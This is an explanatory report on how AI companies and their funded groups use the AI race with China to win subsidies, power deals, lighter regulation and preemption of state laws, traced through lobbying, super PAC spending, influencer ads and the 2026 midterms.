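Coal companies have benefited from the same demand. An April 2025 executive order on coal cited the power needs of AI data centers and directed agencies to look for places where coal plants could supply them. The next month, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep it open, and it later renewed the order. The department's legal ground was an electricity shortage in the Midwest, so it did not need to mention China.

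### What Washington had granted by late 2026

Congress has not extended the chip-factory tax credit to data centers. The July 2025 tax law raised the credit from 25% to 35% but did not change its expiry date, as Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion* notes. Companies must start construction by the end of 2026 to claim it. On November 19, 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years.

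Pat Gelsinger, a former CEO of the chipmaker Intel, cites China to argue for a longer extension. According to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), he notes that China made almost no flat-panel displays in 2004 but, after heavy state funding, had 72% of the LCD market 20 years later. Foreign companies could receive much of the benefit of an extension. The two senators represent Texas and Arizona, where Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan have major plants.

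*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026) argues that the credit already subsidizes data centers and that Congress should let it expire. The credit makes chip factories cheaper to build, which may lower chip prices, though chipmakers could keep the savings. Voters have made new tax breaks harder to defend. *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* (Wu, 2026) describes Congress's October 2026 inquiry into data-center credits for Meta as a response to a widespread backlash against AI construction.

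OpenAI got federal help with a data center in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. In March 2026 the government announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, planned to build 10 GW of data centers and at least 9.2 GW of gas power there. The Energy Department is leasing SB Energy part of the land. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that the government was using federal land and other assets to create jobs, add power and "ensure the United States wins the AI race".

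How much the companies talked about the race depended on the audience. *Portsmouth Data Center*, SB Energy's request for federal help with permits, lists "helping America win the global intelligence and technology race" as part of the project's purpose. In August, OpenAI (2026) told the people of southern Ohio that it would lease about 8 GW for 20 years. It promised jobs, money for local projects and careful use of water, and did not mention China.

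The money for the gas plants came from a tariff deal with Japan. Japan pledged to invest up to $550 billion in the United States in return for a 15% tariff on most of its exports, instead of the 25% that Trump had threatened. The Ohio plants account for $33.3 billion of this. According to Power Magazine, the United States sets up and controls a company for each project. The two governments share its cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States keeps 90%. The AI race may still have helped Ohio get chosen, because energy and AI are both on the deal's list of strategic sectors.

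An official who controls the electricity can also decide which AI company gets it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) includes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in that decision, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken to him. Nine months before OpenAI announced its lease, Altman wrote that governments should not pick winners or losers. When an official can allocate scarce electricity, every AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

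SB Energy told the permitting office that it did not expect federal financing for the data centers themselves. Nvidia provided the guarantee that Friar had once wanted from the government. It agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments under certain conditions, and it will be the site's only chip supplier. OpenAI also holds warrants in SB Energy, which give it the right to buy shares at a set price. They were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. Public help that makes SB Energy more valuable can therefore benefit OpenAI as an investor as well as a tenant.

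### Who pays for a larger grid

The power shortage is real, even if OpenAI gains from pointing it out. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, expects peak summer demand to grow by about 3.6% a year over the next decade. Much of that growth comes from data centers, which are expected to add roughly 30 GW of demand by 2030. A PJM spokesman told Power Magazine that PJM had not known about the Ohio gas project before the government announced it, but welcomed it because the region needs new supply.

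A larger grid could also help people who never use AI. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 5 billion. If serving it adds $300 million to the fixed costs, the average falls to 8.7 cents. If it adds $700 million and the utility spreads the cost evenly, the average rises to 11.3 cents, and households help pay to supply the data center.

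In Ohio, the government and the companies promise that households won't pay for the project's new power plants and transmission lines. SB Energy has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), the project will pay for new plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. The department also expects spare capacity to lower local electricity prices. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts see more potential problems than benefits in the gas project.

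The new supply may also come late. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects the first 0.8 GW of data centers in 2028 to run mainly on the existing grid. In November 2026, Ohio regulators were still considering the first gas plant, a 1.7 GW facility. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) estimates that this initial phase could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Electricity bills do not account for the harm from these emissions.

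Ohio already requires large new data centers in AEP's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. This protects households if a data center closes early or never reaches its planned size. But the requirement lasts up to 12 years, while power plants and transmission lines usually last several decades.

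## Requests for lighter rules, copyright exemptions and limits on Chinese rivals

An exemption from a rule costs the Treasury nothing, so legislators can grant one more easily than a tax credit. Those who invoke the AI race to request an exemption argue that American rules help China because they slow American companies but don't bind Chinese ones.

### When a rule helps China

This argument holds only if the rule slows the development of more capable AI and doesn't apply to Chinese developers. Both would be true if Congress made American developers leave a tenth of their chips idle. But a rule that is easy to comply with wouldn't slow development much, and a rule that covers every product sold in the United States would also apply to Chinese companies that want American customers.

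How much a rule reduces the American lead also depends on the kind of delay it causes. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and Chinese developers advance at a steady pace. If the government takes a month to review each new American model before release, Chinese products will trail by six months instead of seven. The gap stays at six however many models the government reviews, because developers can work on the next model while they wait. They can also use the finished model in their own research that month, so the review delays sales more than it delays capability.

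If a rule slows American research itself by 5%, the Americans do 11.4 months' worth of work each year, so their lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year and lasts a little under 12 years. If the rule slows research by 25%, the lead is gone in about two years and four months. Anyone who says that a rule will hand the lead to China should have a rough idea of how much the rule would slow research.

Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to respect intellectual property in their training data and to keep politically forbidden content out of their models' answers. Beijing may enforce the copyright rule loosely, but complying with the censorship rule takes real work. A comparison of the two countries' rules has to include the burdens on Chinese developers as well as those on American ones.

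The argument is strongest where enforcement is hard. A Chinese company can let anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. If the company has no office or bank account in the United States, a state attorney general will struggle to fine it. The state can still regulate American companies that host the model or build products on it.

### From Facebook to California's safety bill

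Mark Zuckerberg, the CEO of Facebook (now Meta), used the argument before the Senate in April 2018, after a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He agreed that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American companies had to be free to innovate in such areas or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes, which an Associated Press photographer caught on camera, included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

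Illinois already had a law requiring companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. In 2021 TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, agreed to pay $92 million to settle claims that included violations of the same law. The law applied to ByteDance because TikTok had American users. It didn't cover Chinese companies that sold face recognition to the police in China, but those companies weren't competing with Facebook.

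In September 2021, twelve former national security officials wrote to House leaders about a package of antitrust bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. They warned that the bills could cede technological leadership to China and asked for a national security review first. Politico linked all twelve to groups tied to or funded by large technology firms, which is a reason to check the letter's claims. The objection had some basis, because the bills' size thresholds covered the American giants but left out most Chinese companies. Senators later addressed that gap in one of the bills by rewriting it to cover TikTok, but Congress never passed it.

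In 2024 the argument spread to AI safety, when opponents of California's SB 1047 used it against the bill. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down, and it let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Companies with such budgets could easily afford the plan and the audit, but the cost of liability was harder to estimate. a16z warned on its website that the bill would help China. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the rules should be federal because AI was important to competitiveness and national security, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based.

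Wiener was right about headquarters, but the bill's cost threshold would have exempted cheap models from any country. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. On that figure, SB 1047 would not have covered R1, which alarmed Washington a few months later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and he did not cite competition with China.

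### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI (2025) made the fullest version of the argument in its submission for the AI Action Plan. Christopher Lehane, who signed the submission seven months before his letter about the electron gap, wrote that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because US states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

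Lehane proposed that AI companies share information with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They would also receive classified intelligence about threats and an easier path to government contracts. The federal government would gain no power to replace the preempted state rules with its own. Lehane's example of a state rule that needed preempting was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. He also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but most state bills never become law. He did not estimate how much any of the 781 would slow a developer.

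Lehane used the strongest race language in his request on copyright. Fair use is the doctrine that lets people copy protected works for some purposes without permission. He called applying it to AI "a matter of national security", and wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits at the time, and Lehane asked the government to monitor such cases and weigh in.

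He was probably right that Chinese developers already had much of the same data and would not pay for it. It is less clear that losing fair use would slow American developers very much, since they could buy licenses, as OpenAI had already done from several publishers. Licenses would leave less money for chips, and a start-up might be unable to afford them, but a company of OpenAI's size could pay for them and stay in the race.

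Lehane suggested that data centers in allied countries that rely on American technology should have to ban Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. He warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, which would be dangerous in critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable security concern, but a ban would also remove a competitor whose models are free. The proposal also weakens his case against state laws, since American developers can't lose customers to Chinese models where those models are banned.

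Other companies also invoked China, but Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that they did not all want the same things. The table draws on Just Security's roundup of the submissions and on the analysis in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

| Submission | State AI laws | Other requests | Use of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
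| OpenAI | Preempt rules on frontier model security for participating companies | Voluntary oversight, fair use for training | State laws and copyright limits favor Chinese developers |
| Google | Preempt laws that affect frontier models | Fair use, no disclosures that reveal trade secrets | Policy will decide a global competition |
| Meta | Preempt an "unworkable" mix of rules | Government use of open models | Export limits on open models would help China |
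| Anthropic | No request for preemption | Required tests if models pose critical security risks | Theft of one model could undo export controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The federal government should lead | Punish harmful uses instead of regulating how developers build models | The United States cannot afford to lose |

The companies invoked China in ways that fit what they were selling. Meta released its models openly and opposed limits on open models, while Anthropic sold access to closed models and worried about theft. Anthropic also cited national security to argue for a rule that would bind Anthropic itself. Such a rule could favor companies that already run safety tests over newcomers, but it would still place a burden on Anthropic, which preemption would not.

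### What researchers found in submissions and hearings

Carvão and his colleagues read 45 of the published submissions for the Action Plan closely and used Google's Gemini model to sort all 10,068 by author and outlook, with labels such as "accelerationist" and "national security hawk". They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. Industry broadly favored American leadership and light regulation, and venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules. Carvão and his colleagues describe preemption as a defining dispute between industry and civil society groups, which tended to welcome state experiments.

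Their labels are a poor measure of how often companies used China to argue against rules. The instructions to Gemini listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but also required it to classify any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition as hawkish. A company that mentioned China only to get out of a rule could therefore count as a national security hawk. In a trial, a second AI model agreed with Gemini on about 85% of outlooks, but both could have misclassified the same comments.

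*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, examines six Senate hearings with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values. She points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable yet so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims are consistent if regulation would only move development to another country, as the China argument asserts.

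Leach's examples don't establish that senators took the link between free development and American values from industry. Senator Chris Coons expressed concern about the Chinese Communist Party's values in AI at the first hearing, in May 2023. The Nvidia executive Leach quotes on preserving the American lead testified later, at the third hearing, and the CEO who cautioned against copying Chinese regulation testified at the fifth. Coons may well have heard the idea from industry elsewhere, or he may have held it already.

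*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) finds little sign in public comments that companies win over regulators with superior information. Businesses cited significantly less evidence of every kind than other commenters, apart from individuals who offered little information. They relied mostly on websites, and when they cited research it was often their own. OpenAI's submission fits this pattern. In it, Lehane cited surveys about parents and schools but gave no source for the claim that state laws harm American AI.

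### What the argument has won

The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws had produced no statute by late November 2026. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were deemed "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also describes a White House framework released in March and a July proposal in which the Federal Trade Commission claimed that federal policy could override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes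 that the president or the commission has this power.

States continued to pass AI laws. Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

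Colorado is the best example of a retreat. In May 2026 its governor, Jared Polis, replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the federal pressure may only have hastened the change.

In Congress, negotiations have moved away from a blanket ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan proposed in November that state laws more protective than the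 federal one should survive. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which would undo much of what they wanted. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the Democratic gains in the midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard is possible.

The argument had its most visible success in May 2026, when the White House called off a ceremony at which Trump was to sign an order creating a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. It had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. According to Lawfare, it cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails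 Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening.

The victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed an order on June 2 under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how far the order differed from the version he had rejected. A voluntary month-long review is close to the first example above, in which the lead in products shrinks once and research continues.

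By September, Trump was using the argument against some of the companies that had made it. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Altman, Amodei and leaders at Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused, citing competition with China. If China joined such a slowdown, its developers would face the same limits, and the argument would apply only if they cheated. But in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Without an agreement with China, any binding American limit is one-sided and open to the objection that it helps China.

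The courts have given the China argument little weight. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use on the facts before them, and neither relied on competition with China. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the Meta case, said it was "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the companies need the books as badly as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies and carried on building models. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Because ROSS lost, the need to beat China cannot have decided that case either. The court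 distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

### Accusations of copying

American developers have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wanted AI companies, cloud providers and governments to respond together. It also argued that the copying was a reason for chip export controls, because distillation on that scale takes advanced chips. Its complaint about Alibaba followed in June.

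Authors and publishers have noticed that the companies making these accusations trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The cases differ in that Anthropic described fake accounts and evasion of its access limits, whereas much of what American developers copied was openly available, although some of it was pirated. The principle in the ROSS ruling would help the developers, since ROSS had copied a company's material to build a competing product. But they may not be able to use it, because American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. In that case they would have to rely on their terms of service, which are hard to enforce in China, and on requests to Washington.

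If Chinese developers are catching up by copying American models, as alleged, the case against safety reviews is weaker. They have to wait for a model's release before they can copy it, so a review that delays an American model by a month also delays the copy, and the American lead stays about the same.

By August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia and other technology companies objected. A ban would help American developers that charge for their models and hurt American businesses that build products on free Chinese ones. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind of model.

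### Whether a shrinking lead favors speed or rules

Critics and defenders of the argument draw opposite conclusions from America's narrowing lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts that AI matters to national security but asks whether deregulation would help. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a country should not give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. Lehane also wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", but saw this as a reason to remove anything that might slow American companies.

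Lehane's conclusion follows if a slight lead at a particular moment brings a lasting advantage, because a small delay could then decide who gets it. Otherwise Abiri has the better case. The figures he cites compare people's ratings of chatbot answers, so they are weak evidence about military uses. But they show that American developers lost most of their measured lead while the United States had almost no binding safety rules, so something other than regulation must have closed the gap.

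Abiri also argues that good rules need not slow innovation. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. A defender can reply that BYD also had years of Chinese subsidies, and that carmakers don't release a new generation of products every few months. Defenders are also right that following 50 sets of state rules costs more than following one, but that is a reason to have a single national set of rules whether or not China has an AI industry.

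Some safety rules would hurt China. Abiri warns that deregulation can give adversaries the dangerous capabilities a country is racing to build, and Anthropic told the government that the theft of a single frontier model could cause the export control regime to collapse. A rule requiring developers to guard their models against theft would bind only American companies and might slow them slightly, as opponents of regulation predict. But it would also make it harder for a Chinese company to steal a model that an American company had spent billions of dollars developing.

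## Lobbying, advertising and election spending that invoke China

OpenAI signs its letters to the White House, but much of the money spent promoting the race narrative passes through intermediaries, and people who see the resulting ads usually can't tell who funded them.

Before the March 2026 Republican primary, voters around Austin, Texas, saw an ad that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune, the ad mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention artificial intelligence. American Mission paid for the ad. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It gets money from a larger super PAC, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

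A patient voter could have worked this out, because super PACs must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Donors can also fund messages in ways that disclose less.

| Who spends the money | What the public can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A company that lobbies | Quarterly spending, topics, bills, and the agencies and chambers of Congress it contacted | What its lobbyists argued |
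| A super PAC | Donors, payments, and the candidates it supports or opposes | Who is behind a shell company that gives or receives money |
| A dark-money group, meaning a nonprofit that need not name its donors | Yearly totals, and spending for or against candidates | Who gave the money |
| An influencer with a contract | Often a label saying that the post is an ad | Who paid the agency behind the contract |

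Even super PAC reports have gaps, because they name the companies a super PAC pays but may not show whom those companies pay next. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that routing money this way violates FEC disclosure rules.

### What lobbying reports show

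Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than the specialized AI developers do, but their spending is growing faster.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $26 million | Nearly $6 million in the second quarter, $5.9 million in the third |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | $3.53 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.22 million in the first half |

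Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The first-half figures for 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in a year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending. The second-quarter figures for Meta and Nvidia come from Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, and Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further jump in AI companies' spending that quarter. The venture firm a16z also lobbies, but it and its founders have spent far more on elections.

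These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta's totals include lobbying on content moderation, taxes and privacy. They therefore don't show how much Meta spent on AI, let alone on arguments about China.

A lobbying filing that names China doesn't show what the lobbyist argued. A company that lobbies on a bill to restrict chip sales to China lists the bill whether it supports or opposes it, so Nvidia and Anthropic, which disagree about those sales, could file identical entries. A lobbyist who spends a whole meeting warning that state laws help China may write only "federal AI legislation". A count of filings that mention China would therefore include some lobbyists who play down the threat and miss some who play it up.

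### The American Edge Project and the data-center backlash

Before ChatGPT existed, Meta was supporting the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that opposed technology regulation. The group incorporated in late 2019 and released its first ad in August 2020, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*. The ad was an uplifting account of how technology had kept Americans connected during the pandemic, and it didn't discuss policy.

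The group later turned to AI and became less subtle. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that it ran more than 150 Facebook ads over five months warning against AI regulation. The ads repeatedly argued that rules would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. The group paid Meta, which owns Facebook, between $150,000 and $190,000 to run them.

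In spring 2026 the group's chief executive applied the argument to data centers, writing that Beijing could not out-build the United States and was therefore "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the executive cited a Washington Free Beacon article about Chinese state media coverage of data centers and energy costs.

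Chinese outlets do publish such material. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency, lists examples, including an October 2025 video in which the state broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising prices. China offers its own companies subsidies for up to half of their data centers' energy costs, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*.

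Covert accounts have spread the same message. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce comments and images about data centers and electricity bills. In August, the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), about 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy.

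There is much less evidence that any of this changed people's minds. OpenAI banned the cluster it had identified and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. This finding is more credible because OpenAI wants more data centers and could have used a successful Chinese operation to argue for them. However, OpenAI can only see operators who use its products. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in an NPR story, "We haven't found much" (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). He found Chinese state media more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

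The security company Alethea supplied the analysis at the center of a July New York Times article on foreign interference in the debate. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, objects that nearly all of Alethea's examples consist of foreign accounts and outlets reposting or rewriting American journalism, often for foreign audiences. Alethea replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

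A case in Georgia comes closer to showing influence. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, reports that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which has links to China, helped a local coalition block a project near Atlanta. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that groups close to the party have succeeded in one or two places. But the Georgia coalition complained of pollution, noise and higher bills, which are common reasons to oppose a large building. Showing that Beijing stopped the project would require evidence that its money or instructions led the chapter to act, and that the coalition would have lost without the chapter.

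Opposition has also grown too quickly for a few hundred accounts to be a likely cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in August 2026 that 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points, or about 30 million people, from February and March. Americans' views of AI in general barely changed over the same months, as one would expect if people were reacting to construction plans near their homes.

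### Build American AI's influencers

Leading the Future also has a dark-money offshoot, Build American AI. When the group launched in late 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mainly to promote federal rather than state regulation.

Some of its messages reached the public through social media influencers. WIRED reported offers of $5,000 a video, with sample scripts. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases of the campaign. At first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. Later, marketing agencies encouraged them to say that Chinese progress in AI could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security. The scripts suggested making these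 points while cooking or looking after children. Some influencers refused because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

Some of the posts were labeled as ads, but it wasn't always clear who had funded them. Viewers who know only that someone paid for a video can't take its backers' interests into account when deciding how much to trust it. In this case, the backers include AI investors who want Congress to override state laws.

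Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, made the argument under his own name in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Several of his examples, including a headline from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also appear in the Free Beacon article that the American Edge Project's chief had cited. The two industry groups therefore do little to corroborate each other.

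Leamer wrote that a moratorium on data centers "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." He is right that an American moratorium wouldn't bind China. He also claimed that Chinese provinces would "gladly absorb" every megawatt Americans failed to build in places such as Virginia, but this doesn't follow, because Chinese developers are short of chips rather than electricity. If Virginia rejects a data center, its chips will probably go to another state, such as Texas. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would be a greater risk to the American lead because no state could take the chips.

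Leamer ended by asking Congress for a national AI framework that preempts contradictory state rules. A state law on safety audits doesn't stop anyone from building a data center, so his evidence about moratoriums is no reason to preempt it.

### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that favors stronger AI safeguards. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, traces both groups' money.

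Leading the Future has received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, a16z and a16z's founders. It has paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which focuses on Republicans.

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the rival network, has received $40 million from Anthropic. It gave $15.4 million to the Democratic super PAC Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to the Republican super PAC Defending Our Values, and $1 million to a bipartisan super PAC.

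*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the Intercept's analysis of AI election spending, reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. If the condition covers all $40 million, the $24.3 million that the nonprofit gave to super PACs must have come from other donors, whom it does not have to name. The condition has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for policy work that the nonprofit would have done anyway, other donors' money becomes available for campaigns. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

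The AI industry now spends much more on elections than on lobbying. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the midterms. Anthropic gave $40 million, about 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

### The 2026 midterms

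The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to one Democratic congressional primary in New York. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

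After the primaries, the networks pulled back from close races. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races when Sledge published the analysis five days before the vote. Campaign-finance and industry observers told The Intercept that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. But it can also make sense for donors who want allies in Congress to support candidates in safe seats, since those candidates will almost certainly win.

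*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. This was the largest bet on a competitive race, and Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. This is weak evidence that AI money hurt them, because it was a good year for Democrats generally. The ballot measures are more telling, because voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

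### Why the ads left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded the ad that called Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and another that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". The Texas Tribune likewise found that most of the AI super PACs' ads did not explicitly mention AI. Gober's ad invoked China without mentioning AI, so a researcher who searched only for ads about AI would miss some appeals to rivalry with China.

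Both networks backed candidates who invoked the AI race with China on their websites, but in support of different policies. Jessica Steinmann, whom American Mission supported in Texas, promised to cut regulations to ensure American dominance over China in AI. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat supported by Jobs and Democracy, wanted export controls on chips to win the race, and opposed federal preemption.

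The donors' network and Public First's super PACs probably both left AI out of their ads because they chose whatever message would help their candidates win. In a primary, that is usually loyalty to the party's voters. An ad about AI would also remind people who distrust the industry where the money came from. Public First's super PACs avoided the subject even though the group's position is popular. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The content of the donors' ads is therefore weak evidence that they don't believe the argument they use in Washington.

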